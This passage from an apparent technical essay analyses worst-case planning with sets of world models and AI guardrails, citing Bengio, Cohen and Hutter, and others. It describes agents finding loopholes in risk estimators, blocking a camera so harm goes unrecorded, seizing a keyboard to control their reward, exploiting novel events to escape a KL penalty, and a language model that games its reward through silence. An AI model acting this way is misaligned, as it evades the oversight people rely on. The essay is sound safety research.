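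The method is still in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains a language model against the lowest of several reward estimates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) justifies using the lowest estimate by appealing to what amounts to one-sided coverage. Tian and colleagues' experiment suggests that five similar models could easily all fail to provide it.

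### Planning with a set and being checked by it

A planner that knows only what its models predict can't tell whether a plan scores well because it is good or because the models share an error. It chooses plans that rely on shared errors only because they score higher. In another design, a separate system proposes plans and the models only check them, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier and Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. The proposer may be much more capable than the models and may know things about the world that they leave out.

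In the earlier example, 1,000 plans have true values and shared errors that are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. Let the true value measure safety. A check that accepts every plan with a guaranteed value of at least 1 lets through about a quarter of them. The planner that maximises the guaranteed value gets an average true value of 2.29, with an average gap of 2.29 between guaranteed and true value. A proposer that knows the true values and gains more from less safe plans would instead pick the accepted plan with the lowest true value, which averages −1.2, with a gap of 2.6. The two gaps are similar, but the planner's choice is one of the safest plans, while the proposer's is less safe than almost nine in ten. With more plans to choose from, the planner's choice becomes safer and the proposer's less safe.

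This can happen even if the proposer doesn't want harm. In the exploding bandit, an agent that wanted only high payouts favoured the dangerous arms. A good check blocks the dangerous plans it recognises, but among the remaining plans, those that give the agent most of what it wants may well be the ones whose danger the check misses. If training rewards the agent for plans that pass the check and succeed, it can learn which ones do without understanding why they pass.

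The last open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". They expect to estimate risks with a neural network, which will make errors. Their theorem's bound covers every action at once, so it would stop even an agent that is looking for loopholes, but only if the theorem's conditions hold and the calculation is exact. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't limit the loopholes a well-informed agent can find.

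Afrin and Shihab's limit on overstatement has the same weakness. They extend it to searches in which each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, but only if, given everything that has happened so far, the next candidate's error still averages zero and stays within the same spread. This condition fails if the proposer has information about where the judges are wrong, including information inferred from earlier scores.

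Checking is not always the riskier design, however. If the proposer suggests ten ordinary plans and has no reason to prefer unsafe ones, those plans are much less likely to exploit the models' shared errors than a plan chosen from thousands by a planner that uses the models. *CriticJEPA* (2026), subtitled *World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers*, improved a robot planner's control by changing how it generated and judged plans, without changing the world model. Checking is more vulnerable to shared errors than planning when the proposer knows more than the models and its aims conflict with safety, and both may be true of a powerful AI system behind a guardrail.

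### Whether the minimum leads back to familiar plans

Defenders of the worst-case method can reasonably reply that models that fit the same data should agree about plans similar to those in the data and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Disagreement lowers a plan's worst-case value, so the planner should prefer familiar plans, on which the models are accurate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the purpose of pessimism when a system must learn from a fixed dataset. The system avoids regions with little data, even if some of them are good.

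Some methods directly penalize plans that lead to where the models disagree. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one from 2020 called MOReL, in which the planner must assume that the run ends in a halt state with a large penalty wherever the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

The reply works if the models' disagreement grows at least as fast as their shared error. Suppose a familiar plan has a true value of 5, and the models have no shared error on it but have individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five models, the plan's guaranteed value averages 4.42. An unfamiliar plan has a true value of 2 and a shared error of +3. If the models' individual errors on it have a standard deviation of 1, its guaranteed value averages 3.84, so the planner usually stays with the familiar plan. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the average is 4.53, and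 the planner will more often choose the unfamiliar plan, which is worth only 2.

Whether models disagree enough is an empirical question. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the range of the models' predictions as a penalty, states that it assumes these predictions tend to differ where information is lacking. The evidence is mixed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) cites studies in which such penalties tracked the true error inconsistently, and one in which the models' disagreement could shrink while the physical error of their predictions grew.

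A plan can also look similar to the training data when it isn't. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the failed plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real camera image would be. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range of the training data, and forcing all of them into that range didn't reduce the failures. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. A separate small network did help, by inferring from the predicted states which actions would have produced them. Penalising plans whose actions didn't match raised success from 64% to 79% on the cube task and from 39% to 76% on Wall. This checks only whether a prediction is self-consistent, so it could still miss an error that leaves actions and predicted states in agreement.

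In theory, including every model that fits the data well enough makes the models disagree about everything unfamiliar. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) analyses planners that take the worst case over such a set. But it assumes that the given class of candidate models contains the true one, and that the tolerance for misfit is loose enough to keep it in the set.

A set with no restrictions would avoid that assumption. However, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that if the reward for an unseen combination of state and action can be anything, all plans that include even one such combination look equally bad. The planner can then rank only plans made up entirely of recorded steps, which rules out most of what people would want a capable planner for.

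A planner that keeps to familiar actions can still be unsafe. Running the pump with the hidden seal is the most familiar plan, yet every model the guardrail kept gave far too optimistic a prediction for the next cycle.

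## Situations that the planner's own actions create

The plan kept the pump running, which wore out the seal and created the situation in which every model was wrong. A planner's actions can create such situations in three ways: by leading to states that no data describe, by changing how people and machines respond, and by corrupting the measurements from which the models learn.

A complete world model would cover all three, including histories in which people have changed their habits or someone has broken a sensor. But data can test a model's predictions only for histories that have occurred. For other histories, the predictions depend on what the model's builders assumed would stay the same. If all the models share such an assumption and a plan breaks it, they can all be wrong at once, even if they fit past data well.

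### States that no data describe

If two models have made the same predictions so far and differ only about an unvisited state, Bayes' rule has multiplied their weights by the same numbers, so the ratio of their weights is the same as in the prior. As with the worn seal, there is also no reason in the data to add a model that is right about that state.

Control engineers encountered this problem in the early 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its settings while it runs, to control a machine (the "plant") whose properties nobody knows exactly. Researchers had proved that each of several such controllers keeps every plant in a broad class stable. Such a proof is a worst-case guarantee, with the class as the model set.

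The proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*. When the relative degree is one, a sudden change in the input immediately changes the slope of the output, and when it is higher, the output starts to respond more gradually. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined what happens when this assumption is false.

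In their example, the designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1), a transfer function in which s stands for the rate of change. If the input stays at 1, the output approaches 2, and the remaining distance shrinks by 63% every second. The real plant's transfer function is this one multiplied by 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds a fast response. For slow inputs, the extra factor does little more than delay the output by about 0.13 seconds, but it raises the relative degree from one to three, which puts the plant outside the class.

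The controller feeds the measured output back into the input with the opposite sign, multiplied by a gain K. In the designer's model, deviations shrink in proportion to e^(−(1 + 2K)t), so a higher K always makes the loop settle faster. The same is true of every first-order plant with a positive response. In the real plant, the behaviour of deviations depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0.

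By a standard test, the deviations die away only if 229 + 458K is less than 31 × 259, which requires K to stay below about 17. This limit exists because the real plant's output lags half a cycle behind its input at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), so feedback that should oppose a swing reinforces it. The plant passes on about 5.9% of the amplitude at this frequency. If K is above about 17, each trip round the loop therefore makes the swing larger.

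The table shows the calculated effect of K when a constant disturbance of 3 is added to the output and the target is 0.

| Gain K | Measured output in the designer's model | Measured output of the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.07 | grows without limit |

Rohrs and colleagues simulated this case, starting from K = 0.65. Their adaptation rule changes K at a rate equal to the measured output times the error (measured output minus target). With a target of 0, this rate is the square of the measured output. The feedback reduces the measured output to 3/(1 + 2K), which is never 0, so K keeps rising. By a rough calculation from these formulas, K passes 17 after about 800 seconds. By then the measured output has fallen from 1.30 to 0.09, so control appears to improve until K reaches the limit. In the simulation, the output stayed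 settled for a long time while K rose, and then the system became unstable.

With a constant target, Rohrs and colleagues saw the same upward drift for sinusoidal disturbances at every frequency they tried. A smaller disturbance still causes the drift, but the time it takes grows in inverse proportion to the square of the disturbance's size. The system failed faster when the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, becoming unstable within 20 seconds. A similar target at 8 radians per second caused no instability in that time. The oscillating target supplied the dangerous frequency from outside, but in the runs with a constant disturbance, the adaptation alone took the controller into the range where every plant in the class was a bad model.

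The stability proofs also left out disturbances, so two assumptions failed together. With the first-order plant, however, the rising gain would not have made the loop unstable. A worst-case planner that chose K directly from this class would do no better than the adaptation rule, because it would pick the highest K available to reduce the effect of the disturbance.

In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström gives another explanation. A constant target provides enough information to determine only one of the controller's two settings, so disturbances push the pair along a line of combinations that fit equally well. A target that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both. Rohrs and colleagues accept that this can help, but warn that it may protect against only extremely small modelling errors. The two explanations are compatible. The settings were free to move for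 the reason Åström gives, and the movement ended in failure because of the unmodelled response. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later solved the problem for linear plants whose states can be measured, by keeping the adjustable settings within fixed bounds.

### A learned safeguard in new situations

A safeguard learned from people's behaviour can also fail where there are no data. Developers who train a chatbot by reinforcement learning usually penalise it for moving too far from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the chatbot's action probabilities from the base model's. If the chatbot is certain to take an action that has probability p under the base model, the penalty is log(1/p), which is infinite if p is 0.

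The base model only imitates the trusted people, though, and it may give a probability of one in a thousand to an action they would never take, because it can't rule that action out. An agent that takes the action one time in a thousand then has a penalty of 0, although its divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this gets much worse in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted people and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such model and any event that has never happened, there is another program that behaves exactly like the model until the event happens, and then follows a plan with almost the highest possible reward. This program needs Δ extra bits of code to recognise the event and find the plan, so its prior weight is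 at least 2^(−Δ) times the original model's.

Since the event has never happened, the two have made the same predictions and the data have not changed this ratio. When the event does happen, the imitator must therefore give the switch a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more. An agent can make the switch for a total penalty of about Δ bits, however long it then follows the new plan. If Δ is 100 and the agent takes a million actions, the penalty averages 0.0001 bits per action. The result holds even if the trusted people would never act this way.

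More training data hardly helps, because the proof relies on only one simple event that hasn't happened yet. The simplest such event becomes more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Another experiment trained a real language model as the agent. It played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was higher when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. The base model was Mixtral, and the agent had a fixed total penalty of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence.

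The agent with 10 nats also used most of its penalty on silence, with less success. A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this sort would have such a silent teacher. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. This is good evidence that an agent can, for a small penalty, make an imitator behave in simple ways that people rarely do. But the experiment didn't test an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also note that in their theory the behaviour is simple because it earns the most reward, which isn't why silence was simple here.

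They propose that the safeguard replace the imitator's average with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives each action. It chooses these models by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. If one of them is the true description of the trusted people, the safeguard never gives an action more probability than they do, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. In new situations, the models may disagree so much that the lowest probabilities add up to far less than 1. The agent then asks for help with a probability equal to the remainder.

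The worst-case method works best here, because the agent asks instead of acting when its models make different predictions about a new situation. But the theorem assumes that the true model is in the set. If every remaining model wrongly predicts that people would take some action in the new situation, the agent may take it without asking. Nobody yet knows how to compute the ideal version of the method. Where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble as a substitute unless there is a strong argument that it covers the relevant alternatives.

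### Actions that change how the world responds

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models to predict the effects of new economic policies. The models described how people had behaved under old policies, but people behave differently once they understand that the policy has changed. The classic example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

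Esponda and Pouzo (2014) use a simple version in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than the public expects, but the government's model relates unemployment to inflation alone. Suppose the normal rate is 5%, the public expects 2% inflation, and each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. As long as expectations stay at 2%, "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation" fits the data perfectly apart from random shocks.

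Suppose a worst-case planner considers every line through the average of the data with a slope between −0.4 and −0.6. It has to guarantee unemployment of at most 4%, so it raises inflation to 4.5%, where the models predict unemployment between 3.5% and 4%. Once the public expects 4.5% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. If the planner keeps refitting its lines to new data, it will raise inflation to 7% and then to 9.5%. The slope was right and every refit is accurate, but all the models treat the public's expectations as fixed, and each new plan changes those expectations.

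Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper analyses the usual remedy of refitting the model whenever the data shift.

Suppose a group of borrowers would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the default rate by a quarter of a point. If the bank starts by predicting 70%, it will observe 75%. If it then refits its model and predicts 75%, it will observe 76.25%. With further refitting, the prediction and the default rate soon settle at about 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point *performatively stable* because it is the best model for the data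 that its own use produces.

They prove that refitting converges if the data don't respond too strongly. Let ε be the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the model's settings. Let β measure how sharply the slope of the loss function can change, and let γ be the loss function's minimum curvature. Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so refitting converges if this ratio is below 1. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the refitted prediction jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar would happen if drivers all avoided the road where a traffic jam was predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes later methods that reduce the jumps by slowing down the refitting.

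A stable point need not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which refitting converges to the model with the highest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. Convergence also doesn't ensure that a planner's predictions hold for other plans. At the stable point, the bank's prediction of 76.7% is correct for the loans it now offers but wrong for a plan that offers the same people other terms, and the data give the bank no reason to change anything.

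Esponda and Pouzo study how an agent can keep believing a wrong model indefinitely. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent's plan is optimal under its beliefs, which give weight only to the models in its set that are closest to the truth. Closeness is again measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the actions the agent takes, so a model's predictions about actions the agent never takes don't affect it. If an agent keeps updating by Bayes' rule and its behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

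The government from the inflation example reaches one if it wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. With the same numbers, it settles at 2.5% inflation and 5% unemployment, as its model predicts. The model also predicts that eliminating inflation would raise unemployment to 6.25%. In fact, unemployment would return to 5% once the public expected no inflation, but the government never tries this. The false model doesn't affect the equilibrium policy here, because a government that understood expectations but took them as given would choose the same inflation rate. The false model would mislead a government that could credibly commit to zero inflation.

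In another of their examples, the agent's own plan produces the evidence that misleads it. An instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The student's performances are independent of each other, so a very bad one is usually followed by a better one, whatever the instructor does. The instructor's models allow for an effect of praise or criticism but not for this regression to the mean. If performances have a standard deviation of 1 and the instructor criticises every below-average one and praises the rest, the next performance is on average 0.8 better after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and criticises more. An instructor who praised and criticised at random would find the same average change after both.

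The models could include the reactions of borrowers and voters, since these are part of the world. Step-by-step coverage would then hold when people changed their behaviour, but only if the set included their responses to plans that nobody has tried. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the decision-maker doesn't know how the data depend on the model in use. A set wide enough to be safe may again make the guarantee for every unfamiliar plan too low to be useful.

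### Actions that corrupt the record

In the first two cases, new data can at least show that something has gone wrong. But if an action interferes with the measurements, new data can make the models worse.

Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in how they define the harm variable. The first sets it to 1 when harm has occurred, and the second when harm is recorded as having occurred. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. If the recording fails, the data fit the second theory, and the first loses weight.

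For example, suppose a camera records injuries in a warehouse, the two theories start with equal weights, and the guardrail uses α = 0.01. A robot follows a plan that blocks the camera's view and then takes a fast route with a 50% chance of injuring someone on each trip. The first theory predicts a recorded injury on half of these trips, while the second predicts none. The blocked camera records no injuries, so each trip halves the odds of the first theory. After seven trips its weight is 1/129, which is below 0.01, so the guardrail drops it. The bound on the risk of the eighth trip then falls from 0.5 to 0, although that trip still has a 50% chance of injuring someone.

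The theorem about the guardrail still holds here, because the data come from the second theory, which stays in the set, and the bound is correct for recorded injuries. Accurate labels in the past don't solve the problem, because both theories predict them equally well.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the correct theory also classifies tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, so the correct theory doesn't lose weight because of tampered data. This works only if the correct theory predicts that the action would interfere with the record, and if the record doesn't fail by accident. If dust covers the camera, the correct theory loses weight just as it would after tampering.

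### Whether planners seek such situations

The best argument that planners seek new situations is that their search favours overestimates, which are likely to be largest where data constrain the models least. Esponda and Pouzo's example of a monopolist shows how this can happen even with a simple choice. The monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, for revenues of 68 and 20. In each of its models, average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true averages would require a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside both ranges.

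Before it has any data, a worst-case planner with these models charges 2. The guaranteed revenue at that price is 52, and this guarantee holds, while the guarantee at a price of 10 is below zero. After many sales at 2, only the line with a = 40 and b = 3 fits the data. It predicts sales at 2 perfectly, but it also predicts a revenue of 100 at 10, a price nobody has tried. The sales at 2 have ruled out every model that predicted low revenue at 10.

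The monopolist in the example, who maximises expected revenue, tries the high price, sells little and revises its beliefs. In equilibrium it still charges 10 one time in 36, because the closest line in its set predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. Its average revenue equals this prediction, so a monitor that checked only average revenue would detect no error. Sales at each price differ from the line's predictions, but no other line in the set fits them better.

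Other agents have more to gain from novelty. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent under their penalty could wait for a simple unprecedented event. An agent that can cause such an event wouldn't have to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that tries to reach states where harm goes unrecorded. Even a system that only makes predictions can benefit from changing the world. In the bank example, a prediction of 90% has a lower squared error than the stable prediction of 76.7%, because it raises the default rate to 80%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are less evenly balanced. A system that optimised its accuracy while taking its own influence into account would find this prediction, but ordinary refitting doesn't, because each refit treats the data as given.

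The opposing view is that planners usually reach such situations without looking for them. Rohrs and colleagues' adaptation rule doesn't refer to instability, but it raises the gain while a disturbance persists, and the gain eventually leaves the safe range. Cohen and colleagues themselves prove that simple new events keep happening whatever the agent does, and they give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

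A worst-case planner may even have a reason to avoid tampering with the camera. While both theories of harm remain in the set, blocking the camera gains the planner nothing, because the first theory still predicts the injuries and the planner judges the plan by that prediction. Tampering also has no apparent benefit if the camera always works in every model. The planner might still block the camera for another reason, such as to take a shorter route.

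The evidence that systems enter these situations by accident is stronger than the evidence that they seek them out, because it includes ordinary machines and roads, while much of the case for seeking rests on theorems about ideal agents and on small examples. But seeking probably becomes more common as agents become more capable, especially in designs where the models only check another agent's plans. Whether an agent seeks these situations affects what a trial period can establish. If new situations arise by chance, a thousand hours of ordinary operation give a rough estimate of how often they will arise in the next thousand. If an agent benefits from them, it may enter one as soon as it finds out how, and the trial gives no estimate of when that will be.

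## Adding a disaster version of every model

Data can't correct a model's predictions about a situation that has never occurred, so if a planner's models include a pessimistic prediction about it, Bayes' rule won't remove that prediction while the situation remains new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this fact to design a worst-case planner that very probably won't do certain things for the first time, even if nobody has told it what those things are. Their proof assumes that the true world is in the class of models. The safety part of the argument doesn't need that assumption, but without it the class must contain something else that may be just as hard to supply.

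### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a countable class of world models, gives each a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step, it ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. If β is 0.95 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, it keeps the first three. It then finds the plan whose worst-case value over these models is highest. Rewards are scaled so that all values lie between 0 and 1.

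Because such a planner assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar, it would rarely explore. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, which is a person or program known to be safe, and the planner can ask the mentor to choose an action for it. The planner also has a class of models of the mentor. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random from their posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds the guaranteed value of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin. It also asks whenever every plan has a guaranteed value of 0.

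The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1.

### Why the disaster copy survives

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that end with an action. E happens when the history up to and including the latest action is in the set. For example, E could be "the agent opens the main valve". Their class contains every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to recognise E fast enough to check for it at every step without exceeding those limits.

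The *disaster copy* of a model makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. A program for the copy needs only the original program and a check for E, so the class contains the disaster copy of every model in it.

Suppose the disaster copy of the true world has c times the true world's prior weight. Until E happens, the two give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same numbers and the copy keeps exactly c times the true world's weight. The copy therefore can't lose much weight unless the true world does. The inequality behind Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm implies that the probability that the true world's weight ever falls to a fraction q of its starting value is at most q.

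The models that the agent leaves out hold less than 1 − β of the posterior in total, so any model with a weight of at least 1 − β is in the set. The copy is therefore in the set as long as the true world's weight stays above (1 − β)/c. The probability that the true world's weight ever falls that low is at most (1 − β)/(cw).

Now suppose the copy is in the set and the next action of some plan would trigger E. The copy gives this plan a value of 0, so its guaranteed value is also 0. If another plan has a positive guaranteed value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't trigger E itself. With probability at least

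1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

E therefore never happens for the first time through an action that the agent chose. This is Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11.

The theorem requires a β very close to 1. Suppose the true world has a prior weight w of 10⁻⁶, its copy has a fraction c = 10⁻³ of that weight, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β must be 0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹¹, so the agent can ignore only a hundred-billionth of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can be increased by letting the mentor act alone for a while and using the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. If this raises w to one half, 1 − β can be 5 × 10⁻⁶. But c stays the same, because observations before E are equally likely in the true world and its copy.

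The same 1% covers all events whose copies have a relative weight of at least c, because all these copies stay in the set if the true world keeps enough weight. The designers don't have to list the events. One such event may be "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take", if some program can recognise such actions within the limits. The agent also has no reason to trigger E as a means to something else, since the copy predicts no reward after E.

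### The argument without the true world

Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on the copy of the true world, so it needs the true world to be in the class. But all the copies make the same prediction about what happens after E, and any one of them is enough to stop the agent. An argument that isn't in their paper uses all the copies together.

Suppose that every program in the class has its own disaster copy, also in the class, with at least c times the program's prior weight. Before E happens, each copy has made the same predictions as its original, so it still has at least c times the original's posterior weight. The weights of all the programs add up to 1, so the copies together have at least a fraction c of the posterior weight.

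The agent leaves out less than 1 − β of the posterior. If β is at least 1 − c, it leaves out less than c, so the set always contains at least one of the copies. That copy gives a value of 0 to every plan whose next action would trigger E. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

This argument doesn't depend on the true world. For plans that trigger E immediately, the set has one-sided coverage in every possible world, because no plan can be worth less than 0. The conclusion is certain rather than 99% probable, and β can be much lower. If c is 10⁻³ for every program, 1 − β can be 10⁻³, whereas Theorem 11 needs 10⁻¹¹ because it relies on the weight of a single copy.

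The pump example shows how this differs from ordinary pessimism. The four models had constant failure rates, and 1,000 safe cycles removed the two with the highest rates from the guardrail's set, just before the worn seal made the pump dangerous. Suppose the designers had added a copy of each model in which running the pump for the 1,001st time leads to disaster, and had given each copy 1% of the original's weight. The copies would have held 0.99% of the total weight both at the start and after 1,000 safe cycles. With β = 0.991, at least one copy would have been in the set, and the agent would not have run the next cycle itself.

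The proof about imitators by Cohen and colleagues also used, for every model, a copy that changes after a new event. The copies do harm there because the imitator averages over them and the agent can exploit the result. A worst-case planner can't exploit a disaster copy this way, because the copy can only lower a plan's guaranteed value.

One of the argument's three technical conditions is that at least one program must give the observed history a positive probability, or Bayes' rule fails. A program that treats all observations as equally likely satisfies this condition.

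The copies must also be distinct. If ten equally weighted models agree until E and differ only afterwards, they all have the same disaster copy. If that copy has c times the weight of one of them, it has only c/10 of their combined weight. Counting each program as a separate model avoids this problem, because adding a check to two different programs produces two different programs, even if their predictions are identical. Cohen and colleagues use a prior that gives a program of length L weight 2^(−L), so if the check adds k bits to every program, c is 2^(−k) for all of them.

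Finally, the class can't have a maximum program length. If it did, the longest programs would have no room for the check, and the posterior might concentrate on programs without copies. Designers with a finite list of models can avoid this by adding the copies by hand, as with the pump, but then they must choose the events.

### Recognising the dangerous action

The pump's designers would have had to think of the 1,001st cycle themselves. Cohen and Hutter's class makes this unnecessary because it includes a check for every event that a program within the limits can recognise. But some program within those limits must still be able to recognise the actions that people want the agent to avoid. If none can, no copy predicts disaster for those actions, and their guaranteed value may be high.

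Recognising a dangerous action is easier than modelling the world, because the program doesn't have to predict observations and is allowed to flag harmless actions too. For example, a check for "running the pump after cycle 900" would stop the agent before the seal wears out. But if the mentor runs cycle 901 and nothing bad happens, the data refute all the copies for this event, and they no longer stop the agent from running cycle 1,001. A broad description is easier to find, but a harmless case is more likely to refute its copies before the real danger arrives.

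Delayed harm is harder to recognise. Suppose a car is approaching a cliff and E is "the car goes over the edge". Under the disaster copy, a plan that drives over the edge in 100 steps still collects its reward until then, which can be up to 63% of the maximum value with γ = 0.99. The agent might therefore drive on until the car can no longer stop. It would then find that every action triggers E and ask the mentor, who couldn't stop the car either.

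A better event would be "the agent takes an action after which the car will probably go over the edge". In a 2020 post about the paper, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen explains that the theorem applies to such an event too, but that recognising it may take a more complex program than the class contains. The program would have to model how the car brakes, or, for a new pathogen or economic policy, how the pathogen spreads or how people respond. People find these parts of the world hardest to model, and the original guarantee failed because they were left out.

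Whether the true world is in the class also affects how long the check has to be. If the true world is included, its disaster copy can run the true world's program forward to see whether an action leads to harm, as long as the time limits allow this. That might take only a short piece of extra code. If the true world is missing, the same code runs a wrong model forward and may find no harm. The check then has to contain its own correct knowledge of the danger, which adds to its length.

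With a 40-bit check, c is 2^(−40), so 1 − β must be below about 10⁻¹². Forty bits is the length of five characters of ordinary text, and it must also include the code that attaches the check to the program. Every additional 10 bits makes the required 1 − β about a thousand times smaller, so for a 1,000-bit check it is near 10⁻³⁰¹.

Cohen's example of an event is "Everyone is probably about to be dead". He writes that designers need only an upper bound on the computational complexity of such an outcome, not a definition of it. That bound is enough to choose the class, but to choose β, they also need an upper bound on the length of the check. Nobody knows how long a program must be to recognise this event from camera images and sensor readings, though a few hundred bits are probably not enough. A programming language with built-in concepts such as "person" and "alive" would shorten the check,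 but someone would first have to define those concepts correctly.

A set this large also contains disaster copies for harmless new events, such as "the clock reaches step n". Every action triggers that event, so at step n all plans have a guaranteed value of 0 and the agent asks the mentor. A standard code needs at most 28 bits for any number below a million. If the rest of the check takes 12 bits, an agent with 1 − β = 2^(−40) has to ask at each of its first million steps, which is 11.6 days at one step per second. Halving 1 − β roughly doubles this period, so an agent cautious enough for a 100-bit event would never act alone in practice. Even an agent that got through this period would have to ask before other simple new events, most of them harmless.

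Cohen says he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe. He expects much lower values of β to prevent some dangerous behaviour. For example, the agent may have one model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard could be an excellent plan under the keyboard model, but it wouldn't satisfy the operators, so its guaranteed value is low if the satisfaction model is also in the set. This needs no disaster copies, but it works only while the satisfaction model keeps enough weight. That model could lose weight if an operator sometimes presses the wrong key, because the keyboard model would then fit the data better. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal and don't claim that it settles the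 matter.

No computer could run the full agent with a large class of models. As an approximation, Cohen imagines an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the plan look bad. This would defend against shared errors more directly than a fixed ensemble would, because the adversary looks for models that are pessimistic about the agent's chosen plan. But it would protect the agent only if the search succeeded. Cohen thinks that people may never find an approximation that preserves the safety results.

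### What the mentor result still needs

An agent that always asks its mentor is no more useful than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that their agent asks tends to 0, and that in the long run its plan is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Both results require the true world to be in the class of world models and the mentor's actual way of choosing to be in the class of mentor models.

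It matters here that the true world is in the agent's set of models, because the proof depends on learning. If the true world has a positive prior weight, its posterior weight doesn't tend to 0. Every other model either loses its weight or makes predictions that converge to the true probabilities. Eventually all the models in the agent's set are nearly right about what will happen under the agent's own behaviour. The agent keeps asking as long as the mentor might do clearly better, so it also learns enough about the mentor's plan to match it. The proof also assumes that the real rewards always stay above some fixed positive number. Otherwise the guaranteed values might keep returning to 0, and the agent would keep asking. Cohen notes that without this assumption, only the performance results fail.

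If the true world is not among its models, the agent can stop asking and still do worse than its mentor. Suppose it faces the fair coin from the earlier example, with two world models that give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent can bet on heads or tails, or take a safe option worth 0.6, which the mentor always takes. A winning bet gives a reward of 1 and a losing bet gives 0.1, so every bet has an expected reward of 0.55. Whenever one side has come up at least three more times than the other, an agent with β = 0.99 keeps only the model that favours that side. It then values a bet on that side at 0.91, so it bets instead of asking the mentor, who earns 0.6. The share of time with such a lead approaches 1, so the agent's average reward tends to 0.55.

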